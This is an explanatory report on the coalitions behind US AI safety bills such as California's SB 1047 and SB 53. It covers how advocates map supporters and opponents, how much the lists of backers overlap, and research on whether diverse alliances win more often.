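# Coalitions behind AI safety legislation and their unusual allies

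## What is a coalition behind an AI bill, and who belongs to one?

In the United States, AI safety legislation means bills that require the companies building the most capable AI systems to test them, guard them against theft, publish safety plans or report accidents. Legislators in California, New York and Congress have fought over such bills since 2024, and the organisations that lobby on them are an odd mix. CalMatters' *SB 1047*, a page that reproduces the official analyses of California's first large attempt, lists among the bill's supporters a student AI safety team at Harvard, a district council of iron workers, the Latino Community Foundation and a marketing agency.

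A coalition is a set of organisations and people who act together for or against a bill, even if their reasons differ. SB 1047 had three main backers outside the Legislature, and their arguments differed from the start. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote about the risk of human extinction. Economic Security California Action wrote about Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlling access to cloud computing and large models. Encode Justice, a youth-led group now called Encode, stressed testing and cybersecurity. Later supporters can differ even more. An unusual ally is one whose main cause or political side differs from that of the bill's first backers.

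Most of these bills concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Legislators often define them by the computing power used in training, because they want a test that a company can apply before it knows what a model will be able to do. SB 1047 covered new models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Legislative staff estimated in 2024 that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of that computing power. The European Union had set a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

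### How a bill moves in California

The legislator who introduces a bill in California is its author, but the idea often comes from outside the legislature. Micheli (2024) explains in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills* that in Congress the "sponsor" is the legislator whose name is on the bill, while in Sacramento the word usually means the group, or sponsoring organisation, that brought the idea or the wording to the author. What these groups do varies, and there is no clear threshold for how much work makes a group a sponsor. KQED quoted a California Labor Federation official for whom sponsorship meant working closely with the author and helping to run a public campaign, and a taxpayers' lobbyist for whom it meant taking "ownership".

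Using California bill analyses from 1993 to 2014, Kroeger (2022) found in *Groups as Lawmakers* that outside groups sponsored 40% of the bills introduced and more than 60% of those that became law. Sponsored bills still passed more often when Kroeger matched them with similar unsponsored ones. This is decent evidence that sponsorship is associated with success, but matching cannot rule out that groups choose bills and authors that already have good prospects.

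In California, a bill goes after introduction to one or more policy committees, and to the Appropriations Committee if it costs money. Outside groups can testify for or against it at the hearings. Before each hearing, staff write an analysis that typically lists the organisations on either side, according to the California Energy Commission. Lobbyists care about these analyses because staff quote their letters and sometimes act on them. When SB 1047 reached the Assembly, a committee analysis quoted the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint that one exemption required developers to judge a model before they had trained it. The committee's amendments then deleted the exemption, which resolved the complaint but left every developer of a covered model with duties.

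Bills that cost the state money can also be placed on the suspense file, a list from which the Appropriations Committee releases some bills and lets others die. SB 1047 went onto it twice, in May and August 2024, and came off amended both times. An ordinary bill then needs 21 of 40 votes in the Senate and 41 of 80 in the Assembly. If the second house amends it, the first must concur, or agree to the changes. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an action history of SB 1047, shows ten amended versions between its introduction in February and the final vote in August. Supporters had reason to reconsider their position after each amendment.

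Fortune (2024) reported that the Assembly passed SB 1047 by 41 to 9, but the official floor analysis gives 48 to 16, with every member's name, and the action history agrees. Since a bill needs 41 ayes to pass the Assembly, Fortune's figure may be a count from before all the members had voted. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 to 1 on 21 May and concurred in the Assembly's amendments by 30 to 9 on 29 August. Only two of the nine senators who voted no in August had voted aye in May. Six had recorded no vote in May, and one had opposed the bill all along.

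The governor acts last and can sign a bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature. The deadline is generally 12 days, or 30 for the many bills that arrive at the end of a session (Micheli 2024, *CA Legislative Explainer*). At this stage a coalition has to persuade only the governor and the governor's staff. A common tool is the sign-on letter, a public letter to a decision-maker that many organisations sign. Every signatory has to accept the same words, so a letter with many signatures can be rather general. Governor Gavin Newsom received SB 1047 on 9 September 2024 and vetoed it on 29 September. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. The bill's final tally would have been enough in the Senate but six votes short in the Assembly, and the California Budget Center calls overrides extremely rare.

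### How a bill moves in Congress

Congress has more places where a bill can stop. Only a member can introduce one, usually after lawyers in the chamber's Legislative Counsel office have drafted the text. Outside groups can help the member recruit cosponsors. The bill then goes to a committee, whose chair decides whether to take it up. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) notes that committees receive far more bills than they can pursue in any detail. At a hearing, the committee takes evidence from invited witnesses, such as federal agencies, industries and groups representing citizens. Committee members then vote on amendments at a meeting called a markup, so a group that wants a sentence added or removed needs a supporter on the committee by then.

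In the House, majority party leaders generally choose which bills reach the floor. In the Senate, ending debate usually takes three-fifths of the chamber, or 60 votes when every seat is filled, so a minority can hold up a bill that most senators favour. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. Congress seldom overrides a veto, so it typically has to accommodate the president's position earlier on, according to the Congressional Research Service. A group with access to the White House can therefore affect a bill long before it reaches the president's desk.

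California bill analyses list supporters and opponents, but federal bills have no such list. Evidence about coalitions in Washington is less complete and comes mostly from letters, press releases and reporting.

### When federal law overrides state law

Preemption is federal law overriding state law on the same matter. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) explains that Congress can override state rules expressly or by implication. The wording of the federal law determines how much room states keep. A federal floor is a minimum standard that states may exceed, and ChangeLab Solutions gives water quality rules as an example. It contrasts them with the rules on pesticide labels, which lawyers call a ceiling because states may not impose labelling requirements that differ from the federal ones.

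Who will accept a federal AI bill depends on whether it sets a ceiling or a floor for state laws. Companies that dislike fifty sets of rules want a ceiling, while groups that have won, or hope to win, strong state laws can accept a floor. The moratorium that Republicans in Congress proposed in 2025 was cruder than either. It would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws, for ten years in its first version, with no comprehensive federal standard to replace them.

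The White House has continued its push against state AI laws since then. The National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order against those laws on 11 December 2025 and that a White House framework followed on 20 March 2026. An executive order cannot override state laws the way a federal statute can, and the framework asked Congress to pass such a statute. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) described passage that year as unlikely.

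### Agreeing, blocking and enacting

Groups that want the same vote become a coalition when they coordinate by signing one letter, dividing up the legislators to visit, or holding back a demand that would drive away a partner. Official lists record positions but little of this coordination. For SB 1047, several industry associations sent a joint letter against the bill, while Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, sent its own. The official list puts them all in one alphabetical column.

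The lists can also be inconsistent. The final analysis of SB 1047 names the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce as both a supporter and an opponent. The length of a list is a poor guide to influence. An early Senate committee analysis named nine opponents, all of them business or industry associations, while the final one named well over a hundred, many of them start-ups. Opposition clearly spread, but we can't tell from the lists whether those firms changed any votes or influenced Newsom.

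A blocking coalition agrees only on stopping a proposal. Its members can have incompatible reasons and no common alternative, and they need to win at only one stage. A committee chair can refuse to schedule the bill, 41 U.S. senators can filibuster it, or an executive can veto it. An enacting coalition has to agree on the text of a law and stay together through every stage, even though amendments may please one partner and offend another. Supporters of California's SB 1047 won every recorded committee and floor vote in both houses, but the governor vetoed the bill.

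The same organisation can try to pass one bill and block another. Groups that were trying to enact safety rules in California worked to block the moratorium when it came before Congress. Industry associations, which were used to stopping state bills, needed to assemble a majority for a federal one.

### Who takes part

AI safety organisations, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the Future of Life Institute, worry about catastrophes like engineered pathogens, attacks on infrastructure or AI systems that escape human control. They are often the first to back a bill on frontier AI, and they bring technical knowledge, but few have a large membership.

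Children's groups, such as Common Sense Media and parents' organisations, mostly came to AI from earlier fights over social media. Their main concern is chatbots that form intimate attachments with minors or encourage them to harm themselves.

Populist and religious conservatives distrust large technology companies and fear what AI will do to work, family and faith. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, has included several of their causes in a draft federal framework. It covers children's protections, platform liability and intellectual property, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). National-security hawks are more likely to share these conservatives' party than their motives. They worry that China might steal advanced AI or that a terrorist might misuse it. Gladstone AI, a firm that wrote a report on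 such dangers for the State Department, was on SB 1047's list of supporters.

Unions want a say over automation, layoffs and surveillance at work. CalMatters (2024) examined every organisation that had taken a position on at least 25 California bills since January 2023 and found that labour unions tended to get their way while business groups did much worse. However, a count of wins doesn't show whether unions persuaded legislators or most legislators already agreed with them. Performers want control over digital copies of their voices and faces, and SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union, belongs to both groups. Record labels, publishers and authors want permission and payment when companies train models on their work.

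AI companies take different sides, and the official record shows only some of their positions. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in a public letter in August 2024, but the final list of opponents does not include OpenAI or any other leading developer. Business associations such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce lobby for many firms. They usually argue that AI bills would raise costs, harm innovation and cause confusion if every state had a different law.

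### The main fights, 2024 to 2026

- **SB 1047, California, 2024:** the Legislature passed this frontier-model safety bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, in August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.
- **The federal moratorium, 2025:** the Senate struck out the ban on enforcing state AI laws in July, after what the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as weeks of intense debate.
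- **SB 53, California, 2025:** Newsom signed Wiener's second frontier bill on 29 September, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents it as building on a report from experts whom the governor had convened after the veto.
- **The RAISE Act, New York, 2025:** the state legislature passed its own frontier-model bill in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes.
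- **The federal bills, 2026:** Blackburn's framework and the Great American AI Act, which WLF (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in draft in June, are among several competing proposals, none of which has become law.

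## How do advocates map supporters, opponents and possible allies?

Different organisations have influence at different stages of a bill, so advocates keep track of them with a coalition map. The map records which organisations support the bill, oppose it or might become allies, along with their reasons, their conditions and the decision-makers they can reach. Campaigners usually call this power mapping. Campaigns seldom publish their maps, but unions, universities and advocacy groups publish worksheets for making them. The worksheets offer practical advice, but they are not evidence that campaigns with good maps win more often.

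### Start with the people who decide

*Power Mapping* (2026), a checklist from the Californian university Cal Poly Humboldt, starts with the decision-makers, followed by allies and the people who influence the decision-makers. It then covers opponents, the people who can influence them, and groups that might support either side.

The decision-makers on a California bill change as it moves from committees to the governor, so a useful map shows how many votes each stage requires and whose vote is in doubt. By the end of August 2024, SB 1047 had votes to spare in both houses, so support from an organisation that Governor Newsom trusted could have helped the bill much more than support from one more senator.

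Advocates next list the organisations and people who can reach each decision-maker. STRIPED's *How to Conduct Pathways of Influence Research on Key Decision Makers* (2021), a guide from a public health programme at Harvard, recommends checking legislative and campaign websites, donor records, local newspapers and the websites of any organisation the decision-maker is involved in. It also recommends asking friends and colleagues, who know of relationships that no website mentions. Advocates then compare the list with the coalition's existing contacts and resources. If an undecided committee member listens mainly to local unions and the coalition consists of AI researchers, the comparison shows that the coalition should recruit those unions.

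Some campaigns map supporters, opponents and possible allies on a wall. In Cal Poly Humboldt's *Power Mapping Exercise* (2026), participants write the decision-maker's name in the centre of a two-by-two matrix and place everyone else around it with sticky notes. This is quick, but a sticky note has little room for the conditions attached to each group's position. A table with a row for each organisation works better for a bill whose text keeps changing.

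### What to record about each organisation

Each row should give the organisation's position, its date and the version of the bill it refers to. Motive goes in a separate column, because groups with the same position often want different things. Strength of interest is a judgement of how much the group would spend or give up to get its way. Resources include members, money, expertise and access to particular decision-makers. Conditions are the changes that would persuade a group to join or soften its opposition. A red line is a provision whose presence or absence would make the group withdraw its support.

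Public letters can supply some of the information for a map of supporters and opponents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, quotes two such letters at length. Anthropic, which develops frontier models, wrote in support. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wrote jointly to oppose the bill unless it was amended.

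| | Anthropic | California Chamber of Commerce and partners |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Support | Oppose unless amended |
| Motive | Stop competition from eroding safety and disclosure; would prefer a federal law | Limit penalties, disclosure and compliance costs |
| Strength of interest | The bill regulates it directly, but it already follows many of the practices required | Had already sent a detailed letter in July |
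| Resources | Technical knowledge, and the example of a developer accepting the rules | Many member companies |
| Conditions | None stated | Rules based on a model's risk and not its developer's size, stronger protection of trade secrets, at least 60 days to correct violations |
| Red lines | None stated, though it criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates" of 2024 | None stated |

The bottom row is nearly empty because an organisation that publishes the least it will accept invites others to bargain it down to that point. Advocates usually have to learn a group's red lines in private conversation, and outsiders can often only infer them from how the group responded to an amendment. Motives need similar care, since a public letter gives the reasons a group is happy to be associated with, which may not be all of them.

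### Whom to approach, neutralise or leave alone

An organisation is worth approaching if it can reach a decision-maker whose vote is in doubt and could accept legislative text that the existing partners can also accept. A small local group that meets both conditions may be a better use of time than a famous organisation that meets only one, because the famous organisation may take months to recruit and change nothing.

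The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Power Mapping Your Way to Success* (2018) tells advocates to ask what their opponents will lose if the campaign wins, and whether advocates can neutralise the obstacles those opponents create. Opponents of an AI bill can have very different things to lose. A start-up worried about paperwork may drop its objection if the rules apply only to large companies, but a company that rejects any state regulation of AI would still object. The September 2025 amendments to SB 53, for example, raised the bill's revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

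*Power Mapping Tools* (2023), a worksheet from the National Education Association, a teachers' union, also includes a question about how a campaign can keep its own actions from mobilising the opposition. Some organisations are therefore best left alone. The Flasher Barricade Association, a traffic-control trade group, was listed as an opponent of SB 1047 in June 2024. The California Chamber of Commerce had written on behalf of a coalition of trade associations, and the barricade group may simply have joined that letter. If so, advocates would have learned more from an hour with the Chamber than from an hour with each co-signatory.

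Concessions can drive away supporters, so it helps to know what coalition partners won't accept before bargaining with anyone else. The NEA worksheet notes that allies and opponents can switch sides, and advises users to keep revisiting the map.

### Where the information comes from

The obvious place to start is California's legislative committee lists of supporters and opponents, which are official and free. Staff compile them from letters, and the rules for letters explain several of the lists' defects. The California State Assembly's *Position Letters*, a page of rules for its housing committee, requires signed letters five business days before a hearing and makes each organisation responsible for keeping its position up to date. According to the California State Assembly's *Hearing Dates & Deadlines*, the Assembly's water committee leaves late letters out of its analysis. In the California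 Senate Human Services Committee, organisations have to write again after a substantial amendment, and staff may record a joint letter from many organisations as a single letter. Because practice varies, the number of names on a list depends partly on which committee compiled it.

The SB 53 analysis shows how lists of supporters and opponents can lag behind amendments. The amendments were printed less than a week before the hearing, and staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to respond. One amendment removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, yet the Signals Network, a group that helps whistleblowers, remained on the list of supporters. It may have accepted the change or not yet sent a new letter.

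Position letters are a better source than lists of supporters and opponents because they include reasons and conditions, but California does not routinely publish them. Two bills in 2026 would have required the Legislature to put the letters online, but neither got a hearing, according to California Insider's *California Lawmakers Reject Lobbying Transparency Bills to Explore Other Options*. Outsiders mostly see the passages that staff choose to quote and the letters that organisations release themselves.

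Testimony is public, but each organisation says little. In a transcript from CalMatters, the chair of an Assembly committee allows two main witnesses on each side to speak for two minutes each. Everyone else gives little more than a name and an affiliation. A main witness's group has probably coordinated with the bill's author or with other opponents, so the order of speakers is more informative than their number.

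Lobbying filings come closest to measuring effort. Lobbyists in Congress must file quarterly reports of the bills they lobby on. However, Hall, Basseches and colleagues (2024) point out in *CHORUS* that neither the federal disclosure law nor most state laws require a group to say which side it took. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation*, tried to recover the missing positions from federal reports for 2009 to 2022. They had GPT-4 look for wording that revealed a side. When the wording was unclear, a second model inferred the position from networks of groups, lobbyists, bills and legislators. This produced 279,104 positions, about 70% of them from the second model, which was right in 78.5% of test cases. Kim and colleagues kept only the inferences in which the model was at least 90% confident. About two-thirds of all the positions were attempts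 to amend or monitor a bill rather than to support or oppose it.

Kim and colleagues also compared their data with a large collection of public positions on bills in Congress from MapLight, a transparency organisation. Only 13.1% of those positions matched a lobbying report, and the researchers conclude that most groups in MapLight's data do not actively lobby. Some of the gap may come from vague reports or unmatched names, and *Large-N Bill Positions Data from MapLight.org* (2020) notes that MapLight's research process affects what the collection covers. Even so, a public position is weak evidence that a group did any work on a bill.

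### From lists to a table

Once advocates have collected organisations' positions on several bills, they can put them in a table with a row for each organisation and a column for each bill. A cell holds 1 for support, −1 for opposition and 0 for a declared neutral position. A blank cell means that no position is on record. Most cells are blank, because most organisations ignore most bills.

CHORUS is a very large table of this kind. Hall and colleagues collected about 13 million positions that organisations and individuals took on bills in 17 state legislatures. Neither California nor New York is among them, so the dataset doesn't cover SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Researchers at Brown University built a free website for searching the data and drawing coalition networks, which the Institute at Brown for Environment and Society (2024) describes in *New website allows users to track lobbying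 influence across 17 states*.

In the dataset, neutral positions make up 57.5% of Colorado's lobbying records but only 7.3% of its testimony. Hall and colleagues suggest that groups that want to negotiate over wording prefer to do so in private, and that a neutral filing can also hide a group's real view. Advocates who relied on testimony alone would miss many organisations that might still be open to persuasion.

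Mapping is also harder because records can spell the same organisation's name in different ways. Massachusetts records contained 4,371 organisation names, which fell to a little over 2,670 once the researchers had merged the different spellings. They then used a statistical method called a stochastic block model, which groups organisations with similar patterns of support and opposition and groups bills at the same time. The groups of organisations often matched industries, but not always. The exceptions are useful to advocates because an organisation that repeatedly takes the same positions as another sector is a plausible unusual ally.

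### Measuring how much two lists overlap

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two lists. It is the number of members that appear on both lists, divided by the number of different members on the two lists together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The index is 0 when the lists share nobody and 1 when they are identical. If one letter has signatories A, B and C and another has B, C and D, they share two of the four signatories, so the index is 0.5.

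The lengths of the two lists limit how high the index can go. A list of 10 names and a list of 100 cannot score above 0.1, even if all 10 names appear on the longer list. It therefore makes sense to also report the share of names on the earlier list that remain on the later one.

### An example: the supporters of SB 1047 and SB 53

The same Assembly committee heard both of Scott Wiener's frontier-model bills, so its lists of supporters are fairly comparable. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), prepared for a hearing on 18 June 2024, lists 39 registered supporters. The SB 53 list from September 2025 has 56 entries, but three of them are Encode under different names (Encode, Encode AI Corporation and Encode Justice), so it covers 54 organisations.

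Sorting them by type gives the following counts. Each organisation appears once, under its main activity.

| Type of supporter | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety and AI policy groups | 13 | 18 |
| Companies and investors | 20 | 8 |
| Labour bodies | 1 | 3 |
| Children's and youth groups | 0 | 13 |
| Universities and academic laboratories | 1 | 2 |
| Other civic, privacy and economic groups, including Encode | 4 | 10 |
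| **Total** | **39** | **54** |

A few of these classifications are debatable. Some small organisations, such as Denizen and Momentum, are hard to classify, and both count as companies here. Gladstone AI could equally go with the safety groups. The children's and youth row is broad. Nine of its 13 organisations fit easily: the Center for Youth and AI, the Children's Advocacy Institute, Common Sense Media, Design It for Us, Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Parents Television and Media Council, ParentsTogether Action, the Young People's Alliance and the Youth Power Project. The other four are All Girls Allowed, InnovateEDU, NoSo November and Rights4Girls. Encode is youth-led, but the row excludes it in both years because its main subject is AI.

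The main pattern holds under any reasonable coding. In June 2024, safety groups and companies made up 33 of the 39 supporters. SEIU California was the only union, and there were no children's groups. Fifteen months later, the supporters included SEIU, the California Federation of Labor Unions and a district council of iron workers, and children's and youth groups outnumbered companies.

Ten organisations appear on both lists: Apart Research, Depict.ai, Economic Security California Action, Elicit, Encode, Indivisible, Momentum, Nonlinear, Redwood Research and SEIU California. The two lists together contain 39 + 54 − 10 = 83 different organisations, so the index is 10/83, or 0.12. About a quarter of the 2024 supporters were on the 2025 list.

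The result depends slightly on how one matches names and defines support. The 2024 list includes "Economic Security Project Action", but the group appears as Economic Security California Action in the summary at the front of the same analysis. "Safe AI Future" in 2024 and "Secure AI Future" in 2025 may be one organisation or two. Oakland Privacy moved from "support if amended" to support, so it counts as an earlier supporter only if conditional support is included.

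| Coding rule | On both lists | All organisations | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only identical spellings | 7 | 88 | 0.08 |
| Merge obvious variants of a name | 10 | 83 | 0.12 |
| Also treat Safe and Secure AI Future as one | 11 | 82 | 0.13 |
| Also count "support if amended" in 2024 | 12 | 83 | 0.14 |

Of the 20 companies and investors on the 2024 list of supporters, only three were on the 2025 list. In all, 29 organisations dropped off, but they did not necessarily change their minds. None of the 2024 supporters appears among SB 53's opponents. Some may have lost interest or closed, and others may just not have written again. One letter quoted in the 2024 analysis came from a coalition of "labs, startups, and other entities", so a single organiser may have gathered many of the names. If nobody circulated a similar letter in 2025, many start-ups could have dropped off without making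 any decision about SB 53.

The sponsors also changed. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored SB 1047 but is not listed as a sponsor of SB 53, whose third sponsor is the Secure AI Project.

### The opponents

Opponents were far more stable. In June 2024, 21 organisations opposed SB 1047, two of them unless it was amended. In September 2025, nine opposed SB 53, four of them unless it was amended. All nine had also opposed SB 1047, assuming that "Business Software Association" on the later list is BSA, the Software Alliance. The index is therefore 9/21, or 0.43, the highest possible value for lists of these lengths.

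Most of the 12 organisations that dropped off were from outside the technology industry. They included associations for fuel retailers, land title companies, manufacturers and small businesses. Most of those that remained represent technology firms or large business federations.

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Insights Association opposed SB 1047 outright, but said they would oppose SB 53, a much narrower bill, only if it wasn't amended. BSA moved in the other direction. The Chamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association also thanked Wiener for recent improvements to SB 53, which is good evidence that the changes softened their opposition, although they still wanted more.

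Timing limits the comparison. The SB 1047 list dates from June, the middle of a session, and the SB 53 list from the last days of one, so SB 53's supporters had longer to sign up. The iron workers joined SB 1047's supporters later in 2024, so they only look like newcomers in 2025. The June list also predates the September letters in which actors and women's groups urged Newsom to sign SB 1047. Comparing the final lists would probably show more overlap among supporters. It would also show an even steeper fall in opposition, because SB 1047's list of opponents grew so much after June.

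The lists also don't show how much each organization did. A sponsor that helped write the bill gets one line, as does a firm that added its name to a letter. The lists show that the public coalition behind SB 53 was broader, but not who did the work or whether that breadth mattered to any legislator.

### Linking organisations by their arguments

Discourse network analysis compares what actors said, whereas the Jaccard index compares who took a side. Researchers collect public statements and record who made each one, which claim it contained, and whether the speaker agreed with that claim. This produces a network that links actors to claims. *Between welcome culture and border fence* (2021), a study of German newspaper coverage of refugees, explains the next step, in which researchers remove the claims and link any two actors who made the same one. The densely linked clusters are discourse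 coalitions, whose members may never have met.

Two letters about SB 1047 show why the choice of claims matters. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund supported the bill partly because it would help academics and start-ups compete. Chamber of Progress opposed it because it would "entrench the largest incumbent players". An analyst would link the two groups if the claim were "small developers should be able to compete with large ones", but would put them on opposite sides if it were "SB 1047 would help small developers compete". An advocate could use the first claim to find possible allies and the second to identify what still divides them.

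A shared argument can mislead advocates about who is a possible ally, though. In their 2025 letter, the Chamber of Commerce and its partners warned that small developers can build dangerous models, and named the Chinese company DeepSeek, which a safety group could have written too. But they also asked for lighter penalties and less disclosure, which makes an alliance unlikely.

Lemke, Trein and Varone (2024), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence as a Policy Problem*, applied the method to AI policy in Germany. They coded 6,421 statements by parties, interest groups, scientific experts and public officials from parliamentary debates, government consultations and newspapers. Most of the actors treated AI as a matter of technology and innovation policy. Where most actors see AI this way, advocates campaigning about catastrophic risk may first have to change what people think AI policy is about.

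The political scientist Philip Leifeld argues that the method is better than surveys at following a debate over time. A researcher can see an argument spread from one group to another before a formal alliance exists. But the method misses private conversations and gives more weight to organisations that journalists quote often. Coding thousands of statements is also a lot of work for a campaign with little time before a hearing.

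### Can language models predict coalitions?

Advocates might avoid some of this work if AI systems could play the stakeholders. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, using PolicyCast, a dataset of 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses. In one experiment, each model played an organisation and proposed joint action to partners of its choice. The researchers counted a proposal as reciprocated if the chosen partner independently proposed joint action with that organisation on the same policy. Of 74 proposals on 15 policies, 14 were reciprocated, forming seven pairs.

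Even when two simulated organisations each named the other as a partner, the result could be wrong. For a federal programme that gives researchers access to computing power, the simulated NVIDIA and the simulated Microsoft each proposed a partnership with the other, but the real companies had made separate commitments to the programme.

The simulated coalitions also depended heavily on the instructions given to the models. In a simulation of American export controls on chips, none of 77 coalitions connected American and Chinese actors. When the researchers told the models to include a partner from the opposing bloc, 37 of 72 coalitions did. An advocate who asks such a system for unusual allies may therefore get suggestions that don't correspond to real ones.

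In another experiment, Le and colleagues tested persuasion by replaying 121 cases in which a simulated actor had accepted a proposal, with the proposal changed or removed. The actor took the suggested action 5.8% of the time without the proposal, 35.5% with the proposer's full argument, and 40.5% when the action was only mentioned as an option. Because the argument had no measurable benefit over a bare mention, simulated agents are a poor way to test which pitch would win over a union or a church.

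The models did better at a simpler task, predicting which types of stakeholder a policy would affect and whether it would help or harm them. After training on earlier cases, a small model scored 0.62 out of 1 for identifying affected groups and 0.85 for the direction of the effect. Some of the reference answers came from automated labelling, so these scores are less reliable than they appear. A single prompt covering every stakeholder worked better than a separate agent for each. A campaign could reasonably use a model to draft a list of organisations to research, then check each one against letters and voting records.

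Le and colleagues mainly tested GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5, which are far behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, but it would be hard to tell. The researchers had no systematic record of real coalitions to score the proposals against, and public records leave out much of the private negotiation in which coalitions form.

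## Do alliances of unlike groups win more often?

SB 53 had a more varied list of supporters than SB 1047 and became law, while SB 1047 did not. Two bills are too few to show whether variety made the difference, but political scientists have compared coalitions on thousands of other bills. Most recent studies find that varied support is associated with success in some settings. Their findings differ on which settings, and none covers AI bills.

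### Evidence from Europe and Congress

*When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) compared 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, counting a coalition as successful if it got the policy it wanted. Coalitions that combined different kinds of interests did significantly better than more uniform ones on issues that drew a lot of lobbying, but tended to do worse on issues that drew little. Junk argues that mixed coalitions are hard to run and can hurt their members' reputations, and that members have more reason to accept these drawbacks when many advocates are competing. In Junk's account, policymakers facing that competition also worry more about adopting something that lacks broad support.

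SB 1047 drew so many opponents that it would count as a heavily lobbied issue. If Junk's results carry over to California, a diverse coalition should have helped more on that bill than on a technical amendment that few groups noticed.

In the dissertation *Prioritized Interests*, which later led to an article in the *Journal of Politics*, Lorenz (2017) studied 4,757 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014. The outcome was whether a committee marked up a bill or sent it to the full chamber. Lorenz took organisations' positions from MapLight and sorted the organisations into 430 industries and causes. Three drug companies count as one interest, while a health insurer, a doctors' association and a consumer group count as three. A bill's diversity score is the number of interests among its supporters minus the number among its opponents.

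Increasing the score from one standard deviation below average to one above raised the predicted chance of committee action by 9.3 percentage points. The same two-standard-deviation increase in the net number of supporting organisations lowered it by 10.8 points. Campaign contributions from the interests on each side made almost no difference.

Lorenz's coefficients also give a rough estimate of how a bill's odds of committee action change with each added supporter, where odds are the chance of action divided by the chance of no action. For a bill that already has more supporters than opponents, another organisation from an interest already on its side is associated with about 1% lower odds, and one from a new interest with about 2% higher odds. Ten organisations of the second kind would raise a 20% chance to between 23% and 24%. The sponsor matters far more. A bill sponsored by a majority-party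 member of the relevant committee has about 12 times the odds of one sponsored by a minority-party member outside the committee.

The association with diversity appeared under divided government, when no party held both chambers and the presidency, but not under unified government. Republicans held all three in 2025 and 2026, but this result doesn't rule out a benefit for federal AI bills in those years. Only 789 of the bills came from periods of unified government, and the estimate for them is too imprecise to exclude an effect as large as the overall one.

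*Strange Bedfellows* (Phinney, 2017) examines the years before the 1996 federal welfare reform, when advocates for poor people worked with very different partners on some issues but not others. Both they and anti-abortion groups opposed the "family cap", which denied extra benefits for children born to mothers already on welfare. The anti-abortion groups feared that it would encourage abortion, while the advocates objected to the loss of income. The Senate removed a mandatory cap from its bill in 1995, but the final law still ended the federal guarantee of cash assistance. An alliance can help change one provision even when some of its members lose on the larger bill.

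### Evidence from California and federal agencies

*Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?* (Cohen, Struthers and colleagues, 2024) covers the setting closest to that of the California AI bills. It examines 1,914 California Assembly bills from 2001 to 2020 on subjects affected by climate change, such as water, energy and farming. The researchers counted letters of support in the committee analyses and built an index from the number and variety of organisations that wrote, giving no extra weight to frequent lobbyists. As the index rose from 0 to 7, a bill's predicted chance of getting through committee rose from 52% to 84%.

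That is a large difference, but a score of 0 means that nobody wrote in support, so much of the difference may come from having any supporters at all. The index also mixes number with variety. A bill with 51 supporters, mostly of similar types, scored almost the same as one with 23 letters from a more varied group. When Cohen and colleagues separated the two, the predicted chance of success rose from 40% to over 99% as variety increased. Letters alone are unlikely to have caused that increase, and a variety score of zero still meant that a bill had no letters of support.

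Their measure of variety is still useful for comparing coalitions. It is the effective number of types:

N = 1 / Σpᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of supporters belonging to type i. If six of ten letters come from one type of organisation and the other four each come from a different type, N is 1 / (0.36 + 4 × 0.01), or 2.5. N is lower than the five types present because one type sent most of the letters.

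The formula gives 2.6 for SB 1047 and 4.4 for SB 53, using the six types of supporter counted earlier for the two Wiener bills. A simple count of the types present, which is closer to Lorenz's method, rises only from five to six. SB 53's coalition was more varied mainly because companies and AI groups no longer dominated it. But SB 1047 also passed every committee, so greater variety could have affected the outcome only through the governor's decision, which neither Lorenz nor Cohen and colleagues studied.

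Federal agencies also seem to respond to variety. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examined comments that organisations co-signed on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions of different types of organisation, but not from bipartisan coalitions or those dominated by business. Coalitions had more influence when they were larger and richer and when the issue was less prominent. The result on size conflicts with Lorenz's, and the result on prominence seems to conflict with Junk's, although Junk compared mixed coalitions with uniform ones and Dwidar's result concerns coalitions in general.

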